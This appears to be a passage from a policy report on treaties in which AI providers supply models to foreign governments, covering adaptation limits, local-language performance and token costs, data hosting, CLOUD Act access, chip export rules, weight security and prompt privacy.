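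The case for national discretion is that democracies draw these lines in different places. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, which American law protects. An elected government answers to its citizens for such choices, unlike a company in San Francisco. The model is also not neutral when the recipient gets it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, so the home state already uses its buying power to influence what models say. Providers are themselves uneasy about making these choices. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training a model to obey only the instructions its maker thinks good for society would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

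The case for a minimum standard that recipient governments cannot change is that their citizens did not negotiate the guarantee. If a government makes the model omit a massacre from its answers, the answers will still read fluently, with nothing obviously missing. Citizens may have no other model to compare them with, particularly if the treaty has made one provider the country's main supplier. Elections are a weak safeguard because voters cannot punish a government for an omission they don't know about.

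OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows national versions of ChatGPT to change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires information to be left out, each affected answer must show the user what type of information is missing and why. The company also rules out any use of its models for persecution or mass surveillance.

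In the documented case, Estonia, OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that follows the national curriculum and local teaching methods. A curriculum is a government's choice of what to emphasise, so the pilot is a fair test of discretion. It barely tests the floor, because nothing OpenAI has described in it involves hiding a fact.

China is the harder case. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. If a recipient wanted the same from ChatGPT, OpenAI's disclosure rule would require ChatGPT to disclose the omission in every such answer. A provider can enforce a minimum standard like this only while it controls the weights, because anyone who has them can retrain the model. After DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, the American company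 Perplexity published a retrained version in 2025 that answers questions about the killings, and retraining can just as easily add censorship.

OpenAI's red lines on surveillance and persecution cover every deployment, but its commitments on balance and disclosure cover only services it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Those commitments might not cover a chatbot that a ministry built through the API. A treaty should extend the disclosure rule to any service the government offers the public.

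### When a government and its supplier disagree

Anthropic's dispute with the US government shows what can happen when a customer rejects a supplier's limits. According to an opinion piece from Forethought, the government threatened to destroy the company after it insisted that its systems not be used for legal mass surveillance. "Destroy" may overstate the threat, but Anthropic did lose its $1 deal with federal agencies over the dispute.

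A government can argue that legislatures and courts decide which surveillance is acceptable, and that a supplier should not veto uses they allow. The supplier can answer that the law lags behind what AI makes possible, and that it may decline to sell a service for a purpose it thinks wrong. A clause allowing "all lawful uses" would settle this in favour of the government, which in a recipient state may also write the law, while a clause that refers to the supplier's usage policy would favour the supplier, which can rewrite that policy.

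The American government could turn to Anthropic's competitors, but a recipient that has closed its own programme may have no good alternative. A similar dispute could leave it without the service it was promised in exchange. The parties need to name the forbidden uses before signing and ensure that any later dispute doesn't interrupt the rest of the service.

### A workable clause

A treaty could put it this way:

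1. The recipient may write instructions, connect its own documents and use any refusal setting that the provider offers to comparable customers at home.
2. The recipient may fine-tune the newest supplied model for the critical uses listed in an annex, on machines the provider controls.
3. No change may support persecution or mass surveillance, or make the model present a known falsehood as fact. If a law requires an omission, the answer must state what type of information is missing and which law requires it.
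4. Before a fine-tuned version enters use, both sides test it and the original with the same secret questions. The recipient may release it if no harmful behaviour has risen by more than two percentage points.
5. If the parties disagree, a panel of three, chosen in advance, decides within 30 days. The provider may suspend a dangerous change at once, but must keep the original model running.
6. Neither the provider nor the home state may add to these limits without the recipient's consent.

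Testing would be cheap. If 1% of the original model's answers show some harmful behaviour, asking each version about 770 questions gives a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 3%. Testing for eight behaviours would take about 12,000 answers and cost about $300, assuming 5,000 tokens an answer and $5 per million tokens. Some questions should copy the format of the training data, because Betley and colleagues found the effect strongest in that format. If the data are secret, the ministry can supply invented records in the same layout. The parties would have to repeat the tests whenever the ministry retrained on a new base model.

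The sixth provision will be the hardest to get, because a provider that discovers a new danger will want to tighten its rules the same day. The emergency power in the fifth provision lets it suspend the recipient's changes but not restrict the original model. The parties could allow temporary limits on the original model if the same limits apply to customers in the home state and lapse after 30 days unless the panel extends them.

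## Can the provider promise good performance in local languages and institutions?

A model may handle the recipient's national language badly even if the recipient has full rights to adapt it, because the developer had little text in that language to train it on. The size of the problem is hard to estimate because different tests produce very different results.

### How large the shortfall is

The most favorable figures come from Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, which compares scores on Global-MMLU, a 42-language version of a knowledge exam first written in English. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 99.2% as high in Swahili as in English and 98.5% as high in Yoruba. The gap is wider for the company's cheaper models, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 94.0% in Swahili and 87.0% in Yoruba. Anthropic ran all these tests at the highest reasoning setting, which many customers would not pay for.

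Exams translated from English mostly test whether a model can recall what it knows when asked in another language, such as Yoruba. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tried to test command of the language itself. In their translation task, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three smaller models rate from 0 to 1 how much of the meaning survived. Every language is tested with the same English sentences, and the table gives results on the 50 hardest for two of the strongest models tested.

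| Language | GPT-5.5, high reasoning | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Dzongkha (Bhutan) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Finnish | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Kinyarwanda (Rwanda) | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fijian | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Quechua (Andes) | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Some of these gaps come from the languages and not the models. Finnish has one word for "he" and "she", so translating a text into Finnish and back can lose track of who did what, however good the translator. But scores also closely follow how much web text exists in each language. Newer models do better, and the average for the ten languages with the least digital text rose from 0.33 to 0.51 between the oldest and newest models tested. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a steeper drop when text was translated through chains of African and South American languages.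 Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4, and the next-best model scored 43.7.

Burkert's team also had linguists write sentences in each language that depend on grammar English lacks, and kept the ones that fooled models. The best model scored 0.36 at spotting the errors in these sentences, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On ordinary errors, models scored between 0.68 and 0.94, so a ministry could probably use one to proofread letters.

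Few tests of local knowledge start from local questions. OpenAI built one for India, IndQA, with 261 experts there, who wrote questions in Indian languages and the criteria for marking them. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* concedes that the company's models have "substantial room for improvement". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages* explains that the scores cannot be used to rank languages against each other, because the questions differ between languages and OpenAI kept only those that most of its best models failed. Machine-translating an existing exam is cheaper, but *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic, found clear differences between tests made that way and tests that people had written or translated.

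The estimated financial loss depends heavily on the choice of test. If half of the invented state's 100 trillion tokens are in its own language, that work is worth $600 million a year at $12 per million tokens. Assuming usefulness falls in proportion to test scores, Fable's result in Yoruba implies a loss of $9 million a year and Haiku's a loss of $78 million. GPT-5.5's translation score for Kinyarwanda, measured against its score for German, implies a loss of $158 million.

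### Why the same text costs more

A separate problem is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Developers build tokenizers largely from English text, so text in other languages splits into more tokens. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English for the same content, and Ahia and colleagues traced the effect on customers' bills.

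Tokenizers have improved since then. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) tested the tokenizers of widely used 2026 models and found that the median language needs 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, but 1.57 times as many with the one OpenAI introduced in GPT-4o and kept for the GPT-5 family. The ratio for Santali, another Indian language, rose slightly. The table gives ratios for the newer tokenizer, including some from *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026).

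| Language | Tokens needed, English = 1 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.4 | Serval |
| Swahili | 1.4 | Câmara |
| Hindi | 1.6 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Yoruba | 3.1 | Câmara |
| Odia (India) | 5.0 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Amharic (Ethiopia) | 6.8 | Câmara |
| Santali (India) | 13.7 | Arimbur and colleagues |

If the invented state's language needs twice as many tokens as English to express the same content, the state's 50 trillion local-language tokens are equivalent to 25 trillion in English. The extra 25 trillion tokens cost the state $125 million a year.

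The extra tokens also fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. If a text takes twice as many tokens, the window holds half as much of a patient's history. Long jobs can also cross price thresholds sooner. Google charged double for Gemini 3.1 Pro's input once a prompt passed 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation of a software agent that resends its whole history at each step, the French version reached that threshold at step 29 and the English one at step 41. For a while, the French version's total extra cost rose from 41% to 112%.

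Petrov and colleagues found that billing by the character does not remove the disparity, because languages also differ in how many characters they need. French news runs to 18% more characters than the English original. The parties could instead agree to charge the same for the same content in either language. They would count the tokens in documents that exist in both languages, then divide the price of local-language tokens by the ratio of local-language to English tokens. The documents should come from the state's own files, since the ratio varies with the text. For Yoruba, Câmara measured a ratio of 3.1 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found 2.4 on programming lessons.

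At a ratio of two, this would save the state $125 million. The provider would collect $125 million and spend $100 million on computing, so it would still make a little money. Above a ratio of 2.5 it would lose money on every request, and a provider serving Ethiopia would surely refuse. A fairer rule might charge the extra tokens at computing cost. The invented state would then save $75 million a year, and the provider would have a reason to improve its tokenizer because it would earn nothing on those tokens.

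A promise of equal token counts would be much harder to keep. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) found differences between languages even among tokenizers trained on one language each. Still, developers who try can get close. The Indian company Sarvam's tokenizer needs 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English, and at most 2.5 times as many for any of the 25 Indian language versions that Arimbur's team tested.

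Suppliers' prices per token are also hard to compare, because their tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Claude's used 84,000 tokens for a set of English news articles that took other models 52,000 to 54,000. Open-weight models can lose some of their price advantage too. Serval found that Hindi needs 2.9 times as many tokens as English on DeepSeek's tokenizer and 1.6 times on OpenAI's. A DeepSeek model priced at a seventh of an OpenAI model's rate per token would therefore cost about a quarter as much for Hindi. The state should ask every bidder for the price of processing the same hundred documents.

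### What Iceland did

Iceland, with about 400,000 people, is the best-documented case of a government working to get its language into a frontier model. The work began long before the government had a partner. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), a report by the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, describes a state programme that ran from 2019 to 2023 and paid for text collections, voice recordings and spelling tools. Members of the public donated thousands of hours of speech through a website.

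Books were harder to get because authors feared copying and imitation. The Writers' Union agreed to a compromise in which the programme cut manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words, shuffled them and by default left out the authors' names.

In 2022 Iceland's president led a delegation to American technology companies, and OpenAI agreed to work with the country. Icelandic became the first language other than English to feature in GPT-4's development, according to the Ministry of Culture, Innovation and Higher Education's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023). Forty volunteers chose the best answer from each set of four the model produced and corrected it, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the results. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* reports that this method worked with as few as 100 examples, whereas an earlier attempt to fine-tune GPT-3 on 300,000 examples had given disappointing results. GPT-4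 still made grammatical mistakes after one round of this training.

By September 2024 Iceland had made more than 4 billion words available to OpenAI, along with tests that tracked each new model. The ministry says its complaints about rare letters and wasteful tokenization helped improve GPT-4o's tokenizer, which would have benefited other languages too.

Icelandic now scores as well as German in Burkert's translation task. The partnership cannot fully explain this, since Claude Fable 5 does just as well in Icelandic as GPT-5.5. Iceland had published its programme's data under open licences, so other developers could have used it too. Maltese also scores far above what its share of web text would predict. Burkert and colleagues suggest that this may reflect institutional support and carefully translated documents, which Maltese has as an official EU language. A state's archive of translated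 laws may therefore be one of the most useful things it can contribute.

Miðeind, the company that organised the Icelandic volunteers, reports that a three-year European project to build a model for the smaller Germanic languages has €7 million in funding. The invented state would overpay by more than that for tokens in a month.

A newer model can also do worse in a local language than the one it replaces. With the same type of reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 in Dzongkha and the later Opus 4.8 scored 0.62, while both scored 0.90 in Icelandic. With only 50 sentences, some of that drop may be chance, but Bhutan would want to know about it before switching. The state needs access to each new model early enough to test it, and the right to stay on the old one while the provider investigates a decline.

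### Law, crops, clinics and schools

A model can write perfect Kinyarwanda and still give a farmer the planting dates for another country. More training is often the wrong fix. Câmara cites research showing that models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning and produce more false statements as they learn them. Fine-tuning is better for teaching a style or format. For facts that change, such as the list of approved pesticides, the drugs a clinic stocks or this year's syllabus, it is usually better for the state to supply the current document with the question.

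Good answers also depend on the model identifying the right country. When someone asked GPT-4 in Icelandic how many members parliament has, it answered 63, the number in Iceland's Althing. When asked in English, it listed several countries. If a state shares its language with a larger country, the language of a question isn't enough to identify the state. A Senegalese clerk who asks about labour law in French may get an answer based on French law unless the software states the country in every request.

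Supplied documents help only if the model understands them well. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same content and questions in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages. Answers got worse outside English, but the loss in Portuguese was already about four-fifths of the average loss. That is fairly encouraging for smaller languages, though an average can hide a bad result in one of them. Documents also cost more to send in languages that need more tokens. If half of the invented state's reference passages are in a language that needs twice the tokens, the yearly bill for sending them rises from $24 million to $36 million.

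A provider can't sensibly guarantee correct answers about national law, because the state chooses and maintains the documents the model relies on. It could guarantee that the model follows those documents. To check this, a tester could supply an invented fee schedule and see whether the model quotes its figures or the ones it learned in training.

### Effort, a minimum score or a maximum gap

The easiest promise to get from a provider is that it will try to improve performance. A provider could meet a promise of "reasonable efforts to improve Kinyarwanda" just by holding a workshop, so the treaty should list specific steps, such as using the state's data in the next training run and paying a set number of local graders. For a language like Santali, where nobody knows what a good score would be, a promise of effort may be the only one a provider can honestly make.

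With a minimum score, the state knows what performance it will get. If the minimum were 0.70 on the translation task, GPT-5.5 would pass for Dzongkha and fail for Kinyarwanda. But a minimum becomes too easy to meet as models improve.

If the treaty limits how far a model's score in a local language can fall below its score in English, the required score rises as models improve in English. With a limit of 5% on Global-MMLU, Fable 5.2 would pass in Yoruba and Haiku 5.5 would fail. The limit has to cover the cheaper models, because a state would probably use them for routine work. For its main national language, the state should also ask for a minimum score, since a model that was poor in both languages would have no gap. If a model exceeded the limit, the provider could refund the lost value. Haiku's 13% gap is eight points over the limit, so at $12 per million tokens the refund would be about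 $1 per million.

Once money depends on a test score, the provider has a reason to train the model on the test, and if the test is public, it can use the exact questions. Burkert and colleagues keep their exam private for this reason, but a provider sees every question sent to its servers, so the test is secret only until its first use there. The state should write new questions for each release and mix in some old ones. If the model does clearly worse on the new questions than on equally hard old ones, the provider has probably trained it on the test.

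The state has its own incentive to pick questions the model gets wrong. A neutral body could draw the questions at random from real letters, clinic notes and lesson plans, with names removed, and pay local graders to mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### Who owns the contributed data

Iceland gave its data away because it wanted Icelandic in as many products as possible. A recipient state might also do so because better open-weight models in its language would strengthen its fallback if the guarantee failed. This matters most to a state that has agreed to avoid Chinese models. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 reportedly supports 119 languages and dialects, compared with twelve for Meta's Llama 4, though it doubts whether the Chinese models are that much better.

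A state that publishes the data gives up some leverage over the provider. It could instead keep ownership and license the data to the provider for training, in return for the performance promises. It should refuse an exclusive licence, which would make the provider the only company able to serve the language well. The licence should also cover the graders' rankings and corrections, and the state should keep copies so that it could use them to tune another model.

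Once a model has been trained on the state's data, the state cannot take the data back, so a right to withdraw can cover only future training. Authors and people who donate recordings need to know that before they agree. Medical records and private letters should stay out of the training data altogether.

If a recipient has promised not to help others develop frontier AI, publishing four billion words of clean text that anyone is free to train on could count as help. The treaty should therefore say that publishing language data is allowed.

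## Where should the model run, and whose law applies?

Many governments want their files, and the model that reads them, to stay inside the country. IFP notes that strict data-localisation laws already limit what American cloud companies can provide from abroad. But a data centre on national territory gives the state less control than it might expect, because control depends on who holds the weights and which governments can give that holder orders.

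### Five arrangements and their costs

The table shows the estimated cost of running each arrangement for the invented state. Its last row covers only the critical 1% of the state's use.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can stop the service | Yearly computing and extra staff | Local power | Idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service from abroad | Provider, abroad | Provider, home state | $200 million | None | Little |
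| Storage at home, processing abroad | Provider, abroad | Provider, home state | $200 million, plus about $0.1 million for storage | Almost none | Little |
| Provider's own data centre in the country | Provider, on the recipient's soil | Provider, home state, recipient | $400 million | 15 MW | Half |
| Locally owned operator under licence | Operator | Operator and recipient at once; provider and home state slowly, by withholding updates and chips | $410 million | 15 MW | Half |
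| Disconnected government site | Government | Recipient | $19 million | 0.3 MW | Three-quarters |

The $200 million that the provider spends on computing for this state is enough to rent about 3,300 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a year at the November rate of $6.94 per chip per hour. A Norwegian project described below planned 230 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 chips, and at that ratio 3,300 chips need about 8 MW. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs only $7 million a year, though a country with a weak grid may struggle to supply it at any price.

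Idle chips cost far more. A provider with customers worldwide can serve Asia while Europe sleeps, but demand at a national site follows one country's working day. If demand in the busiest hour is twice the average, the site needs 6,600 chips, and the cost of computing doubles. If the state paid the difference, its yearly gain would fall from $700 million to $500 million. Selling the spare capacity to neighbours would be of limited help, because they are awake at the same hours. Building a smaller site and sending the overflow abroad would be cheaper.

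The easiest promise for a provider to make is to store the state's data inside the country. A year of the state's tokens is roughly 400 terabytes of text, which costs about $100,000 to store. But every prompt still crosses the border for processing. Even the storage promise can be hard to keep, according to a critique of Microsoft in the German parliament's lobby register. The critique cites Microsoft's admission to Scottish security authorities that it could not guarantee their sensitive data would stay in Britain.

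A disconnected site has no link to the outside world, so nobody abroad can switch it off. Google has sold a version of its Gemini models for such sites since August 2025. For the critical 1%, two 72-chip racks, one of them a spare, would cost about $9 million a year. Staff could cost more. BTW Media's *Delos Cloud GmbH sells hosted capacity that still depends on racks* describes plans for a round-the-clock centre in Leipzig with 80 workplaces. At $125,000 each, 80 people would cost $10 million a year. The licensed operator in the table has the same staff.

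The weights at a disconnected site also go out of date. If someone carries in a new model every three months, the site runs six weeks behind on average. At the earlier estimate of $21 million for each month of lag on critical uses, this lag costs the state about $30 million a year, more than running the site does. The state would do better to use the newest model over the network and keep the disconnected site as a standby.

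### How an American order reaches data abroad

The host government can inspect a data centre, fine its operator or cut its power. A foreign government can't do any of that, but it may have authority over the company that runs the machines, whose executives and bank accounts are within its reach.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is the best-known example. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland and refused to give to American investigators. An appeals court sided with Microsoft, and Congress then changed the law. A provider must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it keeps them. An order works like this:

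1. Investigators in a criminal case decide what they need. To get the contents of prompts or files they normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause. A subpoena or a lesser court order can be enough for account records.
2. They serve the order on a company that American courts can reach. The Act covers firms that offer communications, storage or data processing to the public, which probably includes anyone selling access to a model through an API.
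3. The company works out whether it controls the data. If an American parent can obtain files from its foreign subsidiary, it can't refuse just because the subsidiary owns the server.
4. The company may object. The Act has a special procedure for a customer who is neither American nor living in the United States, but only if disclosure risks breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. For customers from other countries, the company can ask the court to weigh the conflict of laws under older, vaguer principles.
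5. If the objection fails, the company hands over the data or faces penalties for contempt. A judge can also forbid it to tell the customer.

The Act does not allow bulk collection or give anyone power to stop a service, and it does not require a company to decrypt data it cannot read. A company that complies with an order under the Act can still breach European law, which restricts transfers ordered by foreign courts unless a treaty supports them.

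In June 2025, at a French Senate inquiry into public procurement, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' consent. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened and that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded. His testimony confirms that storing data in France does not rule out American access, though it is not evidence that American officials have read French files.

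### What "sovereign cloud" offers have changed

Within a week of the hearing, Microsoft announced new options for European customers. Staff living in Europe would control engineers' remote access to the systems, customers could hold their own encryption keys, and some software could run on the customer's premises. In January 2026, Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, run by a German company and staffed by EU residents. Both arrangements make casual or secret access harder, but both remain under an American parent company, and it is unclear whether the parent's European employees could lawfully refuse an order that it had to obey.

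Licensing the software to a local owner changes more. Delos Cloud, owned by the German software company SAP, and Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, offer Microsoft's products from data centres they run themselves. TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* reports that Delos and Bleu have agreed to help each other in "extreme scenarios" such as military conflict or cyberattacks. Microsoft has separately promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if a court ordered Microsoft to suspend service.

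Microsoft's promise about its own code might keep a ministry's email running for months, but a frontier model would need the same promise for its weights.

Germany also has a federal cloud that a government agency runs in its own data centres. According to a Bundestag document, this cloud provides a large degree of digital sovereignty. No American parent company controls it, but it can offer a frontier model only if a provider agrees to put one there.

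### The chip rule of November 2026

American law can also reach a site through its chips, even if no American company runs it. The licensing rule of 19 November 2026, mentioned earlier for its effect on Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries, has a second part that applies worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that this part is meant to stop customers from evading export restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

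*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The rule also covers chips that change use after delivery, even if their current holder had no part in the original sale. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

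"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. A B200 scores about 36,000, so the limit is about 330 B200s. The invented state's 6,600-chip site would exceed the limit by renting just over 5% of its chips to Chinese firms. Splitting the work between two buildings networked to share it wouldn't avoid the limit, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

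A locally owned operator would therefore have to screen its customers by U.S. standards or risk losing its supply of chips. The recipient should ask the home state to keep those standards unchanged for the length of the treaty. It should also ask for a promise that binds the whole government, because the Commerce Department issued this rule but, according to its announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

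### What the hosting projects have delivered

OpenAI has announced more of these partnerships than its rivals have, and three of them show that a plan can be far from a working service.

| | Stargate UAE | Stargate Norway | OpenAI for Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced plan | 1 gigawatt, with 200 MW in 2026 | 230 MW and 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 | 4,000 chips, launch in 2026 |
| Position in early December 2026 | Buildings for 200 MW finished, commissioning under way | No direct OpenAI contract; Microsoft to rent 30,000 more chips from 2027 | No reported launch |
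| Owner or operator | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle operate | Nscale, at first with Aker | SAP's Delos Cloud, on Microsoft technology |
| Local use | No published share | "Priority access", no quantity | All of it, for the public sector |

The Emirati project is the largest. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of its first gigawatt at $30 billion, and the whole campus is planned to reach five gigawatts. In exchange for American chips, the United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States. According to IFP, the American government spent a year on high-level talks before the deal. It could hardly do the same for dozens of smaller states. Gulf Industry reports that G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would run it, so the weights would presumably stay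 under American control. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the two buildings for the first 200 MW are complete but still being commissioned.

The Emirates has about as many people as the invented state, which needs 15 MW at its busiest hour. Even if Emiratis used several times as much AI, most of the first 200 MW would be left for others. Serving other countries seems to be the intention. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 2,000-mile service radius, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive sees AI services as a possible export. The host would bear much of the burden, since the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

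Local hosting can also make a service easier to attack. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain in March 2026, and The Straits Times reported in September that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted. Iran's armed forces then named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Emirati officials are now considering spreading later phases of the project across the country and putting some sites underground. A recipient that insists on local hosting should also keep the right to service from abroad.

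Stargate Norway changed tenants before service began. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* named the company as an initial customer of the data centre, which Nscale, a British cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian investor, would own equally. Norwegian start-ups and researchers would get priority, and surplus capacity would go to Britain and northern Europe. But OpenAI never signed a contract with Nscale. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft took the capacity in April 2026. OpenAI then planned to lease it from Microsoft, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. Nscale now manages the project alone. A Norwegian start-up that had counted on priority access could not hold anyone to a specific amount of capacity, so a treaty should attach the local share to the site and bind whoever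 owns or rents it.

The German project is much smaller and closer to what a recipient would want. OpenAI (2025) announced that SAP would expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips for public employees and researchers, which is roughly what the invented state needs on average. Delos had pilot customers for Microsoft's office software by May 2026, including a theatre in Stuttgart, but there are no reports that the OpenAI service has opened. The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* raised the CLOUD Act as an unresolved problem because the service runs on Microsoft's technology. SAP's ownership of Delos should help if Microsoft cannot retrieve the data.

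### Protecting the weights

Providers' main objection to foreign sites is that someone could steal the weights and run the model without safeguards. The host government itself has a motive to steal them, since a copy would restore much of what it gave up. Suppose a theft would cost the provider $10 billion. If a new site adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of theft, the expected cost is $100 million a year, a third of the provider's margin from serving the invented state. If it adds a tenth of a point, the expected cost is $10 million a year, which a modest surcharge could cover.

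RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of security for model weights in 2024. In September that year, Belfield noted that no company yet met the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and that only the top two would protect against a state. Companies have improved since, but a site leased from a government needs one of the top two. In practice, that means very few people with access, guards who answer to both sides, and chips that decrypt the weights only while using them.

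It also means a physical limit on how much data can leave. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, while all the answers the invented state receives in a day come to about 66 gigabytes. If the hardware capped outgoing data at twice that amount, a thief who used all the spare allowance would need 15 days to send out one copy, which gives the provider time to notice.

Encryption on the chip is less dependable when the attacker controls the building. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack that reads traffic between a server's processor and its memory using equipment that costs under $1,000. They could also use the keys they extracted to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Locked racks and permanent observers from the provider are therefore worth paying for.

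In January 2025 the United States created export controls on closed model weights and security requirements for approved foreign data centres, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. These rules could have served as a template, but the Trump administration declined to enforce them, and the November 2026 rule removed most of them, including the export category for weights. Treaty drafters would therefore have to write the security standard themselves. The repeal is not permission to send weights abroad, because Commerce can require a licence by letter, as the June order on Fable and Mythos showed.

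### Chips that could train a model

A large local cluster also gives the recipient some of what it would need to break its promise not to develop frontier AI. At half their top speed, 6,600 B200s could perform 10^25 FLOP, the highest threshold in Scholefield's review, in about 16 days. They would need less than four hours for 10^23 FLOP, the most further training the MIRI draft allows on an existing model. Training the best models takes far more computation than this site could supply in a reasonable time, but the site would be a useful start for a state that also had the researchers.

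If the provider runs the site, it can see what the chips are doing. If a local operator runs it, inspectors would have to check. Belfield describes one proposal in which auditors send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that a chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn nothing about the content of the work. But chips that serve the public are legitimately busy all day, so the test would work best on chips that are supposed to be idle. The parties could also make big training runs harder by leaving out the fast connections between racks. Such runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a model can usually answer questions within one rack.

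The home state may still prefer that the recipient have no cluster. For the recipient, a cluster is insurance, because it could load an open-weight model on the chips as soon as the guarantee failed. A reasonable compromise is a site big enough for the critical uses and some essential services, with the rest of the work done abroad.

### Data embassies and immunities

Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty in 2017 to create a "data embassy", where Estonia keeps copies of its most important registers on its own servers in a Luxembourg government data centre. Luxembourg's authorities may not search or seize the equipment, or enter without permission. Bahrain went further in 2018 with a law that lets foreign customers' data in its data centres remain under the law of the customer's own country.

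These schemes protect data from the state where the building stands. An American court can order an American company to produce files without sending anyone into the building, so calling a site an embassy would not block orders under the CLOUD Act. The immunity would have to cover any data the provider holds for the recipient government, wherever it is stored. A treaty could require American investigators to request such data from the recipient government, which would have to reply within 30 days. Congress should write this into law, because in American courts a later statute overrides an earlier treaty.

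The recipient could offer the provider a similar immunity in return. It would promise that its police and intelligence services would not enter the hall where the weights are stored, or seize or copy them. This would rule out a lawful seizure ordered by a minister, but it would not stop covert theft. The immunity would need an exception for the treaty's inspectors, so that they could check that nobody inside the hall was training a model.

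## Who can read a government's prompts and usage records?

Immunity from search can keep foreign police away from a state's files, but the provider's machines still have to process every prompt. Encryption protects the text only in transit to those machines. The model runs on decrypted text, so whoever controls the machine it runs on could in principle read what an official wrote.

### From the official's screen to deletion

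Suppose a trade official asks a model to compare two fallback offers the night before a negotiation. The ministry's software attaches the tariff schedules, encrypts the request and sends it. For its American and European addresses, OpenAI uses the network firm Cloudflare to decrypt requests inside the chosen region, according to its *Your data* page. Filters check the text for signs of misuse, the model answers, and a copy of the exchange may go into a safety log.

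Which company keeps the log of a ministry's prompts depends on where the ministry bought the service, even if the model is the same. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic handles the data of customers who use its own API. Amazon handles the data of those who buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and Google handles it for those who buy the version that Google manages.

| Stage | Who could see the text | How long it stays |
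|---|---|---|
| Ministry's software | The ministry's administrators | As long as the ministry chooses |
| Entry to the provider's network | The provider and any contractor that decrypts traffic | While it passes through |
| Filters and model | Whoever runs the machines | Until the answer is ready, though OpenAI may cache encrypted working data for up to 24 hours |
| Safety log | Automated systems | Usually up to 30 days |
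| Flagged exchanges | Approved reviewers | Up to two years at Anthropic |

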